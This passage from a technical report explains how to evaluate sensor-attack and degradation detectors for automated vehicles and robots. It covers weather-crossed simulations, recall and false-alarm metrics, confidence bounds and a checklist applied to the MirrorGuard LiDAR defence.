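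The first series varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction. Each had three levels, and the researchers combined them with four degrees of obstruction, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second series of 1,056 added harsher weather and more obstacles, including signs with altered colour, contrast and texture. These are some of the individual results:

| Stop sign | Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m |
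|---|---|---|
| Altered | Clear, high sun | About 0.40 |
| Altered | Described as severe sun glare | About 0.40 |
| Altered | Dense fog, low sun | About 0.02 |
| Partly hidden by a parked ambulance | Clear | About 0 |
| Partly hidden by a tree | Heavy rain, fog, low sun | About 0.70 |

The table has no result for an ordinary sign in the same fog and low sun, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.40 to 0.02 comes from fog alone. Fog alone probably explains much of it, because in the first series denser fog lowered the confidence of the one program shown in detail even when nothing hid the sign. The drop therefore doesn't show that fog makes the altered sign far more dangerous.

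The glare result is also doubtful. The simulated sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, which the paper elsewhere calls night-time, so this may be a test of dusk. The paper also uses "adversarial" for ambulances, trees and pedestrians as well as for altered signs. In this report's terms, most of those situations are attack-free, and in clear weather the ambulance did more harm than the altered sign.

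The study measures recognition, not attack detection, but it shows a problem with using disagreement between programs as an alarm signal. In a real drive at 40 kilometres per hour, a person stood partly in front of the sign. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, the programs agreed almost perfectly because they had all missed the sign.

The researchers describe the number of combinations as a basic limitation, since each added factor with three levels triples the work. They suggest sampling combinations at random or searching near those that have already caused problems. Random sampling is better for estimating rates and searching is better for finding failures, so a builder should keep the two sets of results separate.

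### A degradation detector based on real driving

*Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* (Darab and Witcher, 2023) describes an older project, led by Virginia Tech, that started from real events. The team chose 100 events from 8,960 in a large US driving study, most of them crashes and near-crashes, aiming for variety in weather, road shape, lane and traffic. They then rebuilt the events in a simulator and varied them to produce 1,155 events.

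The sensor data came from models of a LiDAR, a radar and a satellite positioning receiver, based partly on measurements at a test track. The team left out cameras for lack of time. Rain stayed constant in 369 events, increased in 394 and decreased in 392.

A neural network then classified the signals as ordinary noise or degradation. It was right 70.37% of the time on held-out data. The two classes were the same size, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The team split the data at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so variants of one original event could end up in both sets. Splitting by original event would have been a stricter test.

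The network did worse when the team played events back as they would unfold for a car. The team stopped after 44 events because the results were already poor. They had concluded that a useful detector must respond in under a second, since most drivers in the recorded crashes began to react less than a second before impact.

A separate method compared the satellite positions with the car's own motion sensors. It found 16 of 20 simulated drifts, or 80%, using a five-second observation window. With a three-second window, it found as many but raised more false alarms. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%.

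The project couldn't measure attribution because its network had no separate class for attacks, although the training conditions included two imitated hacking effects as well as rain. Darab and Witcher suggested adding classes later. The Virginia Tech institute has since returned to sensor degradation in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025).

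### Scoring the answers

A *confusion matrix* lists how often the detector gave each answer for each true cause. This one uses invented numbers:

| True cause | Incidents | No problem | Degraded | Faulty | Attack | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded by environment | 200 | 10 | 160 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Faulty hardware | 40 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Attacked | 50 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 36 | 6 |
| Attacked while degraded | 50 | 3 | 24 | 1 | 12 | 10 |

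The detector flagged a problem in 95 of the 100 attacks but raised an attack alarm in only 48. Recall was 72% in clear conditions and 24% in degraded ones, where the most common output was "degraded". A paper could truthfully report any of these figures, but "95% of attacks detected" alone would badly mislead readers.

The 48% average also depends on the conditions in which the attacks took place. If 90 of the 100 attacks had taken place in clear conditions, the same detector would have scored about 67%. Recall therefore needs the same breakdown by condition as the false-alarm rate, with the number of incidents behind each figure.

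The matrix covers only incidents, so it leaves out false alarms on days when nothing was wrong. The most useful measure of those is the number of false attack alarms per operating hour, counted separately again for clear air, fog and smoke. An operator can multiply this rate by the fleet's working hours to see how many alarms to expect and how many guards the site would need.

Detection delay should account for the attacks the detector missed. If a detector catches four out of ten attacks within a second and misses the other six, its average delay for the caught attacks is under a second, even though the median attack goes undetected.

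Finally, a test should measure what the robot does. Bouferroum and colleagues connected their simulated LiDAR to a complete driving system. The mirror phantom stopped the vehicle for a median of only 0.88 seconds, but when they added a following car, it hit the vehicle from behind in all five attacked runs without the defence and in none of those with it. A good test also repeats the attack-free runs with the detector switched on, to find out how often it causes needless stops.

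### Frames, events and areas under curves

A detector's recall can be very different when counted by frame than when counted by event. Suppose a LiDAR records ten frames a second during ten attacks, one lasting ten minutes and nine lasting five seconds each. A detector that flags every frame of the long attack but misses the short ones entirely catches 6,000 of the 6,450 attacked frames, so its recall is 93% by frame but 10% by event.

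Event scores can overstate a detector's performance if one alarm anywhere in the attack counts as success. ADoPT, the LiDAR check described earlier, had a false-alarm rate of 4.5% per scan in its dense test. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would still raise at least one during 90% of five-second attacks, which last 50 scans each. The tester should therefore decide in advance how soon after the attack starts an alarm has to come and how long a gap makes two alarms count as separate, and should apply the same rules to false alarms.

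Many papers summarise a detector by the *area under the curve*, where the curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5. The area gives false-alarm rates that no operator would accept the same weight as acceptable ones, so a detector with a larger area can be the worse choice.

A detector with a larger area under the ROC curve can catch fewer attacks at a low false-alarm rate. For example, a detector with an area of 0.95, whose scores for attacked and attack-free frames follow bell curves of equal width, catches about 8% of attacked frames at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per frame. Another detector has an area of only 0.80 but catches about 60% at the same rate. It recognises those frames by a trace that almost never appears in attack-free data, and does no better than chance on the rest.

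Mixing weather conditions can also inflate the area under the ROC curve. Suppose 5% of both the attacked and the attack-free data is foggy, and a detector separates the two perfectly in clear air. In fog it always gives very high scores, with or without an attack. Its overall area is still about 0.95, although in fog it does no better than guessing.

### How much a clean record proves

Frames from the same fog bank are not independent, so they prove less than their number suggests. A rough formula for the number of independent observations is

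effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of observations, m the number from each fog bank and ρ the correlation between observations from the same bank. The earlier warehouse example had 18,000 foggy windows on 12 mornings, or 1,500 per morning. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 119 independent windows, and with 0.5 only 24.

A tester can avoid guessing ρ by using a *block bootstrap*. In this example, software would repeatedly draw 12 mornings at random from the recorded 12, allowing repeats, and calculate the false-alarm rate for each draw. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true rate. The range is approximate because 12 mornings are few.

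This method fails when the test produced no false alarms, because every draw then gives zero. But zero false alarms in a test doesn't mean a rate of zero. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a detector runs for 300 attack-free hours without a false alarm, the test rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one false alarm per 100 hours. A fleet of ten robots could still have a false alarm every ten hours. Ruling out rates above one per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 attack-free hours without a false alarm.

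The limit is much weaker for any single type of weather. If 15 of the 300 hours were foggy, the limit in fog is 3/15, or one false alarm every five hours. Even that is too optimistic if the 15 hours came from only three mornings. With three independent cases, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%, so the detector might raise a false alarm on more than half of all foggy mornings. Running ten robots through the same fog doesn't help much, since they all test the detector on one fog bank.

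The same calculation applies to attacks. A detector that catches 20 out of 20 independent attacks could still miss up to 14% of them.

### New weather, new attacks and an informed attacker

A detector will meet conditions that its builders never recorded, so some of the test data should be of kinds it hasn't seen. The tester should hold back whole fog banks, whole sites and at least one type of degradation, not just random frames. If the builder tuned the detector on fog and smoke, steam or dust would be a good test.

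Testing a detector on attacks unlike those in its training data can reveal just as much. Bouferroum and colleagues trained five neural networks and other learned detectors on recordings of real mirror attacks. The best of them, LMNet, found 98% of the false points when its training data included the mirror's angle, but 50% at angles outside the trained range. After training on simulated data, all five found at least 96.6% of the false points in new simulated drives, but on real recordings at most 2.9% of the points they removed were false.

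The older defences CARLO and ADoPT did no better against this new attack, missing all 191 mirror phantoms. Both look for objects injected by laser, whereas mirror phantoms come from the LiDAR's own pulses. A detector's high recall for one attack is therefore little evidence that it will catch another.

The test should also include an attacker who knows the detector. In *A Comprehensive Approach, and a Case Study, for Conducting Attack Detection Experiments*, Sabaliauskaite, Ng and colleagues (2017) tested a small robot driving towards a foam wall, with attackers who knew the alarm threshold and chose false distance readings to stay below it. They compared seven detectors on effectiveness, speed and durability, and examined how much damage an undetected attack could do. Those detectors are now old, but a similar test is still a sensible minimum. If the robot's alarm threshold depends on the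 weather, the test should also let the attacker choose the weather.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues also excluded a source of false alarms from their test. The robot's speed and direction varied as it started, so they switched detection off for the first 10 centimetres of a 1.2-metre approach. They reported this openly, but a robot that starts and stops all day would spend much more of its time in that phase. Readers should look for similar exclusions in every paper.

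### A checklist applied to MirrorGuard

MirrorGuard is one of the more thoroughly tested recent defences. It searches a LiDAR scan for large, flat, upright surfaces and for points that seem to lie behind them. A mirror is opaque, so such points can't be direct echoes, and two reflections make them unusually dark. MirrorGuard removes the points if the evidence persists over several scans, usually at least four. In the table, recall is the share of false points removed.

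| Question | MirrorGuard |
|---|---|
| What does an alarm mean? | A reflection is present. The software doesn't judge whether anyone intended it. |
| Does the test cross attacks with degradation? | No. Weather and lighting are outside its scope. |
| Are the attacks real? | Partly. There are nine real recordings from one site with one LiDAR, and 133 simulated attack drives. |
| Where do the attack-free data come from? | From 27 simulated drives with the reflection off (4,844 scans) and two real city drives (459 scans). |
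| What is the recall, and in what unit? | 96.3% of false points in the real recordings. By event, it responded in all nine, at the latest one scan after the first labelled phantom scan. |
| How many false alarms per hour? | It removed nothing in the 4,844 simulated scans. At ten scans a second, that is eight minutes, which rules out only rates above about 22 an hour. |
| Do the statistics allow for related frames? | Yes, the intervals come from a block bootstrap, but one site remains one site. |
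| How long is the delay? | Points in suspect directions reach the driving software after 0.73 seconds, others after 0.13. |
| What happens to the vehicle? | In simulation, it stopped in all 20 attacked runs without the defence and in none of 20 with it. |
| Did tuning and test data overlap? | Slightly. Two thresholds came from the opening of one test recording, but using other recordings instead changed recall by about one percentage point at most. |
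| Did the attacker know the design? | Yes. Making the phantom about twice as bright cut recall to 89% on the real recordings and 82% in simulation. |

These are strong results for removing mirror phantoms in clear air, but they give little reason to use MirrorGuard as an attack alarm in a warehouse. The test covers only the two kinds of clear-air data, and the software would also respond to harmless reflections.

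A builder should also test the detector near glass before installing it. A LiDAR can detect a real person through a glass door, but the person would appear behind a flat, upright surface and look darker than usual, so the software might remove them from the scan.
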